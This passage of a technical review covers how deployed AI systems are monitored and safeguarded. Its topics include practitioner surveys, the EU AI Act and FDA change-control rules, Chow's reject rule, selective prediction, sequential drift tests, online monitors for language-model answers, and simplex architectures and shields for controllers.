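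In the survey, 59% of the systems combine more than one model, though not necessarily as a backup. The interviewed teams said they send easy tasks to cheaper models or need separate models for speech and text. Some keep an old model running because a newer one would break their workflow. Pan and colleagues do not list voting or protection against failure among the reasons, although reliability was the practitioners' biggest development challenge.

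### Obstacles named at the NIST workshops

The workshops behind the 2026 NIST report give more detail on the obstacles. In April and May 2025, Rao and colleagues held three meetings, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 participants. In all, about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part. The organisers took notes instead of recording the sessions, so their quotations are near-verbatim.

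Many of the obstacles came from a lack of information. Participants lacked high-quality reference answers for evaluating a running system, and they often couldn't see what an outside supplier's application did with their data. Employees sometimes used AI services on personal accounts, which the organisation couldn't monitor. One participant doubted that asking users for feedback would help, expecting only unhappy people to answer pop-up surveys.

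Other obstacles were cost and unclear responsibility. Monitoring costs more when a person has to review the outputs, and one participant said that building it requires support from customers, who otherwise have no incentive to pay for the extra feature. The Finnish architects had described a similar attitude among customers in 2020. Participants also asked who should do the monitoring, who must fix the problems it finds, and what to do after an alarm.

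How people interact with AI systems made up a larger share of what participants discussed than of the research literature. Participants wanted to know who was using a system, for instance, because a mistake has different consequences for a child than for a doctor. Rao and colleagues suggest that this side of monitoring may be relatively unexplored.

### What volunteers can and cannot show

None of these groups was a random sample of the people who run AI systems. The five Finnish architects came from the researchers' existing industry contacts. Naveed and colleagues recruited most of their 91 respondents through social media and direct messages and paid the other 28 through a survey platform. More than half of the 91 had at most three years of experience. The agent survey was shared at events for agent developers and through professional networks, and only teams whose company policy allowed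 it could give interviews. At the large NIST workshop, about 84 of the 157 participants described themselves as academic researchers, although people could choose more than one role.

The choice of participants can also favour a particular outlook. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 42 people, 14 of whom worked for MoovAI, a Canadian company that develops quality assurance for AI. These 14 probably notice quality problems more often than most developers do. In the agent study, by contrast, the researchers looked for deployed systems, so teams whose agents had failed early were less likely to be included.

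Such accounts are good evidence that a measure exists somewhere and that engineers face particular difficulties with it. One architect's use of a default output shows that the idea is practical in at least one setting. Practitioners from Finland to the United States, recruited in different ways, report that organisations give monitoring too little money and attention, and their agreement makes the finding somewhat more credible. But accounts from volunteers can't establish what share of all systems has a safeguard. Pan and colleagues advise against reading their percentages as fixed rates of use.

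Interviews also cannot establish that a measure works. An architect who is satisfied with voting may never have compared it with a single good model, and a team that trusts its monitor may not know what the monitor has missed.

### What the law demands in Europe

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, makes part of this practice a legal requirement. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Most of these rules don't apply to the self-driving car in the running example because the EU regulates vehicles under separate law.

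Article 15(4) requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, but they don't have to. A company could comply without a spare model if it reached the required resilience in another way. The article doesn't define how much resilience is enough.

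Article 26(5) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor it on the basis of the provider's instructions. The quality of the monitoring therefore depends heavily on those instructions. An employer told only to "review results regularly" would have little idea what to look for. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

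Article 72 requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system that collects and analyses performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime. The monitoring must follow a written plan and be proportionate to the risks. Article 72 goes further than the other two articles because it prescribes an activity and a document, but it sets no maximum missed-failure rate and doesn't require a live evaluation of the monitor.

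The surveys above cannot show whether these duties change behaviour, because practitioners answered them before the duties took effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

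Companies preparing for those dates must largely work out their own methods. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe the Act's operational guidance as limited. Together with staff at a bank, they turned Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist of questions for developers of recruitment software. They leave its empirical evaluation to future work.

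In their example, a firm builds a recruitment tool around another company's language model. The firm is responsible for making the finished tool comply with the high-risk rules, but it may not know enough about the model to prove that the tool does. The employer who uses the tool knows even less about the model but must still supervise the tool.

### Planned changes and monitoring in the United States

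US federal agencies have continuous monitoring requirements for their own use of AI, which Rao and colleagues trace to a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget. For medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has concentrated on how a product may change after approval. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a significant change, which is awkward for a model that needs retraining as hospitals and patients change. The manufacturer can instead describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

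Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, such a plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol should cover the data, retraining, performance tests and how the update reaches users. The guidance is more specific than the European articles about which steps to document, but the manufacturer still proposes the tests and the standard that the new version must meet. A plan is also optional and is mainly meant to control updates, while a device can perform worse without any update because the patients have changed.

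In September 2025, the FDA was still asking the public how to detect that kind of decline, including how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, which data to rely on, and what should trigger a response.

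## Theory of refusing inputs and raising alarms

Deciding when a system should refuse an input or raise an alarm is partly a mathematical problem. The answer depends on how harmful an error is compared with an interruption, and on how common errors are. Some monitors also provably can't work without extra information, however well engineers build them.

### When to answer and when to refer

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing, and referring the input to someone else costs c. If p is the probability that the system's best answer is right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. The system should therefore answer only when 1 − p is at most c, which is the same as

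p ≥ 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule, which comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings by these machines. The rule's present form dates from 1970.

If c = 0.2, an error is five times as bad as a referral, so the system needs to be at least 80% sure to act. A car would act on the label "cyclist" at 90% and hand over to the driver at 70%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, a 2020 paper, points out that the system doesn't need to know the exact probability, only whether it is above the threshold, which is 80% here.

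*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a general form of the rule for errors with unequal losses. The system finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and refers the input if that loss is greater than the loss from a referral. Suppose the loss is 10 for ignoring a real cyclist, 1 for braking for a shadow, and 0.2 for a handover. The camera software estimates a 5% chance that an object is a cyclist and a 95% chance that it is a shadow. The expected loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for treating the object as a shadow and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for treating it as a cyclist. Both are above 0.2, so the car should hand over, even though the object is very likely a shadow by the software's estimate.

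These costs are hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of setting the cost of disengaging an autopilot. Franc and colleagues add that the costs may come in different units, such as injuries and minutes of delay. Engineers can avoid the problem by fixing the highest error rate they will accept among answered inputs and maximising coverage, or by fixing the coverage and minimising the error rate. Franc and colleagues proved that all these approaches lead to the same kind of rule, in which the system answers when its expected cost is below a threshold, and that they differ only in the threshold.

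A target error rate applies to the average over all the inputs a system answers. If the target is 1% and most inputs carry almost no risk, the system can answer some inputs that have a 5% chance of error and still meet the target. Anyone relying on one of those answers faces a higher risk than the target suggests.

### Selective prediction

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied this approach, known as selective prediction, to deep neural networks. They combine a trained model with a selection function g. The system answers input x when g(x) = 1 and responds "don't know" when g(x) = 0. The selective risk is the error rate on the inputs it answers. Raising the confidence threshold for answering usually lowers this risk, but it also lowers coverage, the share of inputs answered. A risk-coverage curve plots the risk at every level of coverage, and engineers can use it to choose an acceptable combination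 of the two.

Their method finds a threshold in four steps:

1. Take labelled examples that the model didn't train on, and sort them by the model's confidence.
2. Try a threshold and count the errors among the examples above it.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate that is reasonably compatible with that count.
4. If this upper limit is below the target, try a lower threshold to gain coverage. Otherwise, try a higher one.

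The third step uses the same reasoning as the calculation of failure-free miles. Showing with 99.9% confidence that the true error rate is below 1% takes 688 answered examples, even if none contains an error, because 0.99^688 is just under 0.001. The method also has to allow for trying several thresholds, since one might look good by luck. With 5,000 examples it tries 13 thresholds, so it divides the permitted 0.1% chance of being wrong by 13.

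Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Their model got about 6.5% of the photographs wrong when it had to answer every time. They used about 5,000 photographs to set the thresholds and about 5,000 others to check them.

| Target error rate | Measured error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 96.0% |
| 3% | 2.6% | 89.7% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 84.7% |
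| 1% | 0.9% | 78.6% |

Lowering the selective risk from 5% to 1% meant refusing about 20% of the photographs instead of 4%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who handles the refused photographs. Selective risk excludes them, so it doesn't count the mistakes a tired human reviewer makes on them.

### What the confidence score has to get right

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Chow's rule depends on calibration, at least near the threshold. Suppose a model reports 85% confidence for a group of images but gets only 70% of them right. With c = 0.2, the system answers all of them at an expected loss of 0.3 each, compared with 0.2 for a referral. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best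 trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different categories.

Geifman and El-Yaniv note that selective prediction only needs the confidence score to rank answers well. Engineers set the threshold by counting errors on labelled examples, so if a model overstates its confidence by the same amount everywhere, they choose a higher threshold and performance doesn't change. But if it overstates its confidence only at dusk, wrong answers at dusk will rank above correct answers in daylight. To reach the target error rate, the system then has to refuse many daytime images that it would have labelled correctly.

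The choice of score can greatly affect the error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same kind of model on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, at 60% coverage. The error rate was 10% when the score was the network's highest output, and above 20% when the score was based on how much the output varied as they randomly switched off parts of the network.

Good ranking on the labelled examples may not carry over to later inputs. The guarantee assumes that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as those examples. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, cite a study in which a model detected significantly fewer polyps when the medical centre or lighting changed. A threshold that kept errors to 1% at one hospital could allow far more at another, and the confidence scores might not show the increase.

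### Restrictions written in advance

An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions under which it may operate, which might include only dry motorways in daylight at speeds below 60 miles per hour. This is also a selection function, but engineers define it before release, setting g(x) = 1 only if every condition holds. It doesn't use the model's confidence, so it can keep the car out of automatic mode in snow even if the model is confidently wrong about snowy roads.

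Pan and colleagues use the term "operational envelope" for a similar specification for AI systems in general. It covers the intended users, the expected inputs, and assumptions about software tools, drift and attacks. For a recruitment tool, the envelope might include only English-language applications for office jobs. Evidence about the tool's reliability would then not cover applications in Finnish.

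The car also has to recognise when it has left its domain, and the sensors that detect snow or darkness make mistakes too. Suppose the model is wrong 1% of the time inside the domain and 30% of the time outside it. If 2% of the inputs it handles are undetected ones from outside, its overall error rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 1.6%, which is more than half again as high as the rate inside the domain.

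A self-driving car can encounter an overturned lorry even if its operating domain is limited to dry motorways in daylight. Nobody can write a condition for a danger they haven't thought of, so a domain works best alongside a confidence check on each input. Each restriction reduces coverage, however. If 90% of driving falls within the domain and the confidence check refuses a fifth of those inputs, the car handles only 72% of driving by itself.

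### Why most alarms may be false

A failure monitor with seemingly good error rates can raise mostly false alarms, because correct outputs usually far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 outputs if 2% are wrong and if 0.2% are wrong.

| | 2% wrong | 0.2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 20 |
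| True alarms | 160 | 16 |
| Missed failures | 40 | 4 |
| False alarms | 490 | 499 |
| All alarms | 650 | 515 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 25% | 3% |

In general, if p is the share of outputs that are wrong, m the missed-failure rate and a the false alarm rate, then

share of true alarms = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a].

The monitor is equally good in both columns, but a smaller share of its alarms are true in the second because the system it watches makes fewer mistakes. An operator who checks 32 alarms to find one real failure may soon stop checking carefully, which is the alert fatigue that practitioners reported. For half the alarms to be true in the second case, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.16%.

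Chow's rule can be used to decide whether alarms are worth investigating. After an alarm, the probability that the output is wrong equals the share of alarms that are true. Checking is worthwhile if that share is greater than the loss from a check divided by the loss from an error. If 25% of alarms are true, the loss from an error needs to be only about four times the loss from a check. If 3% are true, it needs to be about 32 times as large. A hospital might investigate alarms even at 3%, but a music service probably wouldn't.

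A second monitor can check just the outputs that the first one flags. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, about 13 true alarms and 25 false ones remain in the second case, so a third of the alarms are true. But missed failures rise from four to about seven out of 20. If both monitors rely on the same signal, the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms, so adding it will help very little.

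### Checking again and again

Monitors for drift track the error rate over many outputs instead of judging each output separately. An engineer might test every day whether the error rate has risen significantly since release. An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but only if the engineer runs it once, at a time chosen beforehand. Twenty independent tests would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, since 1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64. Daily tests on accumulating data reuse the earlier data, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows more slowly, but it keeps growing as long as monitoring continues.

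*Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) describes this problem in tests that compare two versions of a website. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) demonstrates it with simulated surveys with no true effect. Repeating an ordinary 5% test after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, greatly increased the number of false positives. Tests designed for continuous checking kept the false positive rate below 5%.

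One simple remedy is to divide the permitted 5% among all the tests. This wastes evidence because it ignores the overlap between them, and later tests get such a small share that they can hardly detect anything.

A sequential test keeps a running score that stays valid however often engineers check it. The score can work like a gambler's capital, starting at 1. Suppose a 10% error rate is acceptable and the engineers fear it has risen to 20%. Each wrong output multiplies the capital by 0.2/0.1 = 2, and each correct output multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. If the true error rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 1, so the bet is fair. In a fair or losing game, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Raising an alarm at 20 therefore limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm to 5%, even if the engineers check after every output for years.

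This method takes time to detect a change. If the error rate jumps to 20%, the capital takes about 67 outputs on average to reach 20. Reducing the chance of a false alarm to 1% means waiting until the capital reaches 100, which takes about 104 outputs. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the error rate rises only to 15%, the same bet takes nearly 800 outputs to reach 20.

### Telling harmful drift from harmless drift

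In practice, engineers rarely know which error rate to bet on. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore developed a test that works without such a guess. It has three ingredients: an upper limit U on the error rate before release, a lower limit L on the error rate since release, and a tolerance for changes too small to matter. The monitor raises an alarm when

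L > U + tolerance.

Suppose the model got 10% of 1,000 labelled images wrong before release. The alarm threshold is set at 17.5%, which adds 2.5 percentage points for chance and 5 for tolerance. After release, the model gets 25% of the first few images wrong, but with so little data the lower limit L on its true error rate is only 12%, so no alarm sounds. As more data arrives, L rises to 18% and the alarm sounds. Podkopaev and Ramdas construct L so that it stays below the true error rate at all times with high probability, so false alarms remain unlikely however often L is checked.

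Because the test measures errors, it ignores changes in the inputs that don't affect the model's performance. It can be hard to tell by eye which changes those are. When Podkopaev and Ramdas altered images of handwritten digits in several ways, moving the digit harmed the network most, although a person might consider this the mildest change. In another experiment, only the densest fog consistently caused a significant decline in performance. A monitor that compares input statistics could raise an alarm for light fog, leading engineers to try to fix a model that still works.

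The guarantee assumes that outputs are independent. If a car's camera records the same lorry in 30 consecutive frames, 30 wrong labels are much weaker evidence than 30 mistakes about different lorries. Counting each encounter once would be safer.

A long period of good performance can also hide a sudden decline, because the version of the test for gradually changing data averages all errors since monitoring began. Suppose a system gets 5% of its first 10,000 outputs wrong and 20% of all later ones. Its average error rate doesn't pass 10% until after another 5,000 outputs. To remedy this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does.

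This weakens the guarantee, because if each test has a false alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at least 1/δ outputs, or 20 outputs when δ is 5%. To guarantee an average of at least 10,000 outputs between false alarms, engineers must set δ to 0.01%. In the betting example, this raises the delay from about 67 outputs to about 207.

### Stopping a language model partway through an answer

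A monitor may also check repeatedly within a single answer. If a language model produces a mathematical solution in 20 steps, a monitor that scores every step has 20 chances to raise a false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple remedy. A second model scores the answer as it grows, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. The paper sets this threshold by counting false alarms per complete answer instead of per step, which accounts for all the checks.

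Suppose a developer has 99 correct answers for setting the alarm threshold and wants a false alarm rate of at most 5%. As a safety margin, the formula adds one imaginary answer and counts it as a false alarm. The threshold may therefore flag at most four of the 99, since (4 + 1)/100 = 5%. The 5% limit holds on average over all the sets of answers the developer might have collected. A stricter version holds for nearly every such set, but it uses a more cautious threshold and typically needs more examples.

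Even with a fixed limit on false alarms, how many failures a monitor detects depends on the score it uses, and Schirmer and colleagues found large differences between scores. The share of alarms that are true also depends on how often the model fails. One of the models they monitored solved 90% of the problems and another solved 26%. If a monitor detected 80% of wrong answers and flagged 5% of correct ones, 64% of its alarms would be true for the better model and 98% for the weaker one.

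Some of the more elaborate monitors in the comparison, which use sequential tests, detected more of the wrong solutions than the simple threshold did, but much later. The simple threshold typically stopped a wrong solution about halfway through. The better choice depends on whether the beginning of a bad answer can already do harm. All these monitors need labelled examples that resemble the answers the model will give in use.

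### Limits on recognising unfamiliar inputs

A detector for unfamiliar inputs usually learns only from familiar ones, because nobody can collect everything the system might encounter. Sometimes this training can't work. Suppose a self-driving car's training data included plastic bags but not small animals, and the two look exactly alike in poor light. Suppose also that about 1% of familiar inputs and half of unfamiliar ones have this ambiguous appearance.

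If 1% of familiar images and half of unfamiliar ones are ambiguous, whether a system should accept ambiguous images depends on how common unfamiliar images are. When one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, 100,000 images include 999 ambiguous familiar ones and 50 ambiguous unfamiliar ones, so accepting ambiguous images produces fewer mistakes. When one in ten is unfamiliar, the counts are 900 and 5,000, so refusing them is better. The training data are the same in both cases and don't show how common unfamiliar images will be, so no method that learns from those data alone can choose the better rule in both cases.

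*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a detector can learn to recognize inputs unlike its training data. To succeed, a method must approach the performance of the best detector available to it as the training data grow, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in a specified range. The paper proves that no method can do this in several broad settings, including some in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, but that success is possible in some narrower settings. The theorems therefore rule out a detector that works for every possible input, but they don't imply that every detector fails in practice. Later experiments measure how well particular detectors work.

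Extra information can narrow down what an input might be. For example, a heat-sensitive camera would distinguish a bag from an animal that looks similar on an ordinary camera. Restricting a system to an operational design domain, the set of conditions it was designed for, excludes many unfamiliar inputs in advance. Engineers can also collect examples of the unfamiliar inputs they consider most likely, although a detector built with these examples may work only on similar inputs.

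### Limits on estimating accuracy without correct answers

Inputs and outputs alone are also not enough, in general, to determine how accurate a system is. When the city reverses the right of way at the unmarked junction, the model's outputs and confidence stay the same because the images do. If the model was right 95% of the time before the change, it might be right only 5% of the time afterwards. A monitor without access to correct answers receives identical data in both situations, so it must give the same estimate of accuracy. Even an estimate of 50% would be wrong by 45 percentage points in both cases.

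*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that, without assumptions about what has changed, estimating a model's accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible model for the new conditions. The paper also proposes a practical method, which assumes that the relationship between confidence and correctness stays about the same. Suppose a model is 90% accurate before release, and 90% of its confidence scores are above 0.7. If only 75% of the scores are above 0.7 after release, the method estimates that accuracy has fallen to 75%. If accuracy falls but the scores don't change, the estimate stays at 90%.

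Another possible assumption is that the mix of inputs has changed but the correct answer for each input hasn't. Suppose a model gets 2% of daytime images and 10% of night images wrong. If the share of night driving rises from 10% to 50%, engineers can calculate that the overall error rate will rise from 2.8% to 6% without labelling new images. They need enough night images in the original data to estimate the 10% error rate. They also can't confirm the assumption from unlabelled data, and Podkopaev and Ramdas doubt that it is realistic in many cases. During an epidemic, for instance, a disease may become more common while mutations change its symptoms.

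*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) presents a method that needs no correct answers after release. It tracks how many inputs exceed a threshold and raises an alarm when the number increases significantly. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) object that such methods rely on hard-to-check assumptions about the model's calibration. In an experiment where they gradually added noise to images, a label-free monitor included for comparison raised no alarm.

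### What a few correct answers add

Most of these assumptions are unnecessary if people can get the correct answers for even a small number of inputs. If they check a random sample of 200 recent outputs and find that about 10% are wrong, the true error rate is probably within about four percentage points of 10%. This is true even if the right of way has changed, because the people checking know the new rule.

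Zhang and colleagues combine human checks of a few outputs with a second model's guesses about many more. Suppose the second model judges 1,500 outputs and estimates that 10% are wrong. People check a separate 100 and find that 14% are wrong, while the model's estimate for those 100 is 9%. The model is underestimating errors by about five points, so the corrected estimate for the 1,500 is 10% + 5% = 15%. This correction works on average even if the second model is poor, but the result is then less precise. Zhang and colleagues use these estimates in the kind of sequential test that Podkopaev and Ramdas developed.

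The researchers tested the combined method on a language model that answered test questions. At each step, the monitor received one question with its correct answer and 15 without. The researchers introduced harder questions at step 200, and the model's average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The combined method, which also used a model's guesses for the 15 questions without answers, raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for a test that used only the correct answers. The language model answered roughly 3,500 questions between steps 280 and 500. Using a stronger model for the guesses brought the alarm forward to about step 450, still about 170 steps after the error rate had passed the limit.

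## Theory of limiting outputs and switching to a backup

A monitor that needs hundreds of outputs to detect a decline can't prevent a first fatal mistake. Preventing one requires a component that checks each action before it happens and can overrule the model. Under certain conditions, engineers can prove that this protection works even if they can't verify the model itself. The proof only has to cover the component that overrules the model, which can be small and simple.

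### The simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential design of this kind, the simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper. An advanced controller, such as a neural network, runs the system most of the time and performs well, but nobody has verified it. A baseline controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A switch, also verified, selects which controller runs the system.

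Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, call a state recoverable if the baseline controller can keep the system safe from then on. The switch repeats the same steps in every cycle:

1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The switch works out what state the system would be in one cycle later.
3. If that state is recoverable, the system carries out the action.
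4. If not, the baseline controller takes over.

The proof is short. Write f(s, a) for the state that follows when the system takes action a in state s, and b(s) for the baseline controller's action in that state. Engineers need a set R of states that contains no harmful state and has the property that

if s is in R, then f(s, b(s)) is in R.

If the system starts in R, it then stays in R. The switch accepts an action from the advanced controller only if the next state would be in R, and otherwise the baseline controller keeps the system there. The proof does not depend on how the advanced controller chooses its actions, so it holds even if the network is badly trained.

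R is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no controller could prevent the crash. For simple systems, engineers can calculate R in advance. For complicated ones, the switch can simulate the backup manoeuvre during operation and check that it ends somewhere safe, although noise and modelling errors make longer simulations less accurate.

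Sha argues for a simple backup because complexity leads to bugs and budgets are limited. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on the 2001 paper, gives the formula behind this argument: the failure rate is proportional to complexity divided by development effort. With equal effort, a controller one tenth as complex would fail one tenth as often. The formula is an assumption chosen to fit these principles rather than derived from measurements.

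Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, cites the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should therefore keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Sha adds that engineers must also verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt or delay the simple component.

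### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its backup controller needs 0.5 seconds to react and can then brake at 6 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

v × t + v² / (2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 m.

If the switch checks the gap ten times a second, the car covers another 2 m between checks at a steady speed, so the backup must take over before the gap falls to 45.3 m. If the advanced controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² between checks, the threshold would have to be about 46.5 m.

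On a slippery road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², the car needs 10 + 66.7 = 76.7 m to stop. A switch set for dry roads could hand over to the backup with only 43.3 m left, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. This could happen even with bug-free software and a correct proof, because the proof assumes that the car can brake at 6 m/s².

The engineers could assume a braking deceleration of 3 m/s² on every road. The backup would then take over at 78.7 m, which is 33 m earlier than necessary on a dry road. Alternatively, the car could slow to about 14.7 m/s, at which speed it could stop within 43.3 m even on the slippery road. Both options give a stronger guarantee but make the journey slower or more interrupted for passengers.

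### Returning control and intervening gently

In early simplex designs, the baseline controller stayed in control until somebody re-enabled the advanced one. Phan and colleagues added a rule for switching back automatically. They tested it on a simulated rover that drives to a target among obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s. At top speed, the rover's state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away: 0.2 m for braking, 0.2 m as a safety distance and 0.01 m for blind spots between sensors. The advanced controller, a neural network, regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The gap between the two distances prevents constant switching between the controllers.

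A switch can also make the ride uncomfortable if its only response is to brake as hard as possible. Hobbs and colleagues describe a filter that instead changes the proposed command as little as safety requires. If the planner wants to accelerate towards a slower car, the filter might first reduce the acceleration slightly and brake only later. This gives smoother control but generally takes more computing power.

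### Shielding

A shield is an output restriction that an algorithm derives from a written safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents two kinds of shield for systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. One gives the learner a list of permitted actions. The other checks the learner's chosen action and replaces it if the rule forbids it. The second kind also works with a finished model that was trained without a shield.

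Building a shield takes four steps:

1. Engineers write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "in the next step".
2. They write a simplified model of the surroundings that covers everything that could happen after each action.
3. An algorithm treats the situation as a game in which the system tries never to break the rule and the surroundings always make the worst possible move.
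4. The algorithm finds the states from which the system can keep winning. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to one of them.

One of the paper's examples is a water tank that must never run dry or fill up to its capacity of 100 litres. An open valve lets in one to two litres a second, and up to one litre a second flows out. The valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A filter that checked only the next second would allow the valve to open at 94 litres, even though three seconds of inflow could add six litres and fill the tank.

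Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the system never breaks the rule and that the shield forbids no more than necessary. It forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did afterwards. Both proofs depend on the model of the environment. If something happens that the model excludes, the algorithm counts the game as won, and the guarantee no longer holds.

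Many systems cannot rule out every possible violation, because even the best action may carry some risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) studies *probabilistic* guarantees, which instead limit how likely harm is. MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are models in which the same action can have different results by chance.

### Doer and checker

Engineers working on vehicle safety use a similar division called doer/checker. The doer is a complex component, such as a car's path planner. The checker is a simpler component that compares each of the doer's outputs with explicit limits and blocks any that fail. The engineers can then concentrate their verification work on the checker. A moving car also needs a safety channel that can bring it to a safe stop when the checker blocks a path.

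Sha illustrates the idea with a program that sorts lists. A fast, unverified program sorts the list, and a checker makes sure that it only rearranges items and that the final list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if a person does the first sort instead of a program.

Checking that a list is sorted is easier than sorting it, but there may be no way to test whether a car's steering command is correct. A checker can still calculate whether the car could recover after the command. Sha's rule rejects commands that might make the system unstable and accepts all others without proof that they are correct. This can prevent a crash, but it doesn't ensure that the car goes to the right destination.

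### What happened in simulations

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four kinds of simulation. The shields prevented violations and often sped up learning. In a driving simulation, the car with a shield never hit a wall, while the car without one was still crashing at the end of the experiment. In an underwater video game, the shield enforced rules about when to surface without changing the player's performance. In a water tank simulation, learners found the best strategy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

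A shield could also lead to worse solutions. In one test, a robot had to cross a grid without hitting walls or another moving robot. It found the best path only when it could rank three actions for the shield to choose from, rather than propose just one, and received no penalty for forbidden actions. The shields in the grid tests used an exact model of the surroundings, so these tests couldn't show what happens when the model is wrong.

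Training with a safeguard can also produce a model that is dangerous without it, because the model may not learn to avoid the actions that the safeguard blocks. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum. For some networks, a filter replaced every unrecoverable action with a safe one, and the network learned only from the safe actions. Without the filter, all 1,000 test runs of these networks ended in an unrecoverable action, typically within about 15 of the 500 steps. Networks that were penalized for unrecoverable actions during training proposed none in the same test.

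The rover also shows how much a backup can slow a system down. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 journeys and was in control for an average of about 16 seconds in each of them, while the network's test runs without a backup lasted an average of about 14 seconds in total. To reduce the interruptions, Phan and colleagues kept training the network while the backup was driving. They then tested the network alone at several stages, using the same 1,000 starting points each time.

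| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

Retraining made the network safer and more successful, but the final version still proposed an unrecoverable action in eight runs, so the rover still needed its backup. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing.

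This method simulates what would have happened if the network had stayed in control. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) favors retraining on the backup's actions because this needs no simulation and takes less computation. Phan and colleagues had warned that a network given the backup's actions as examples to copy could learn to imitate the backup and perform worse.

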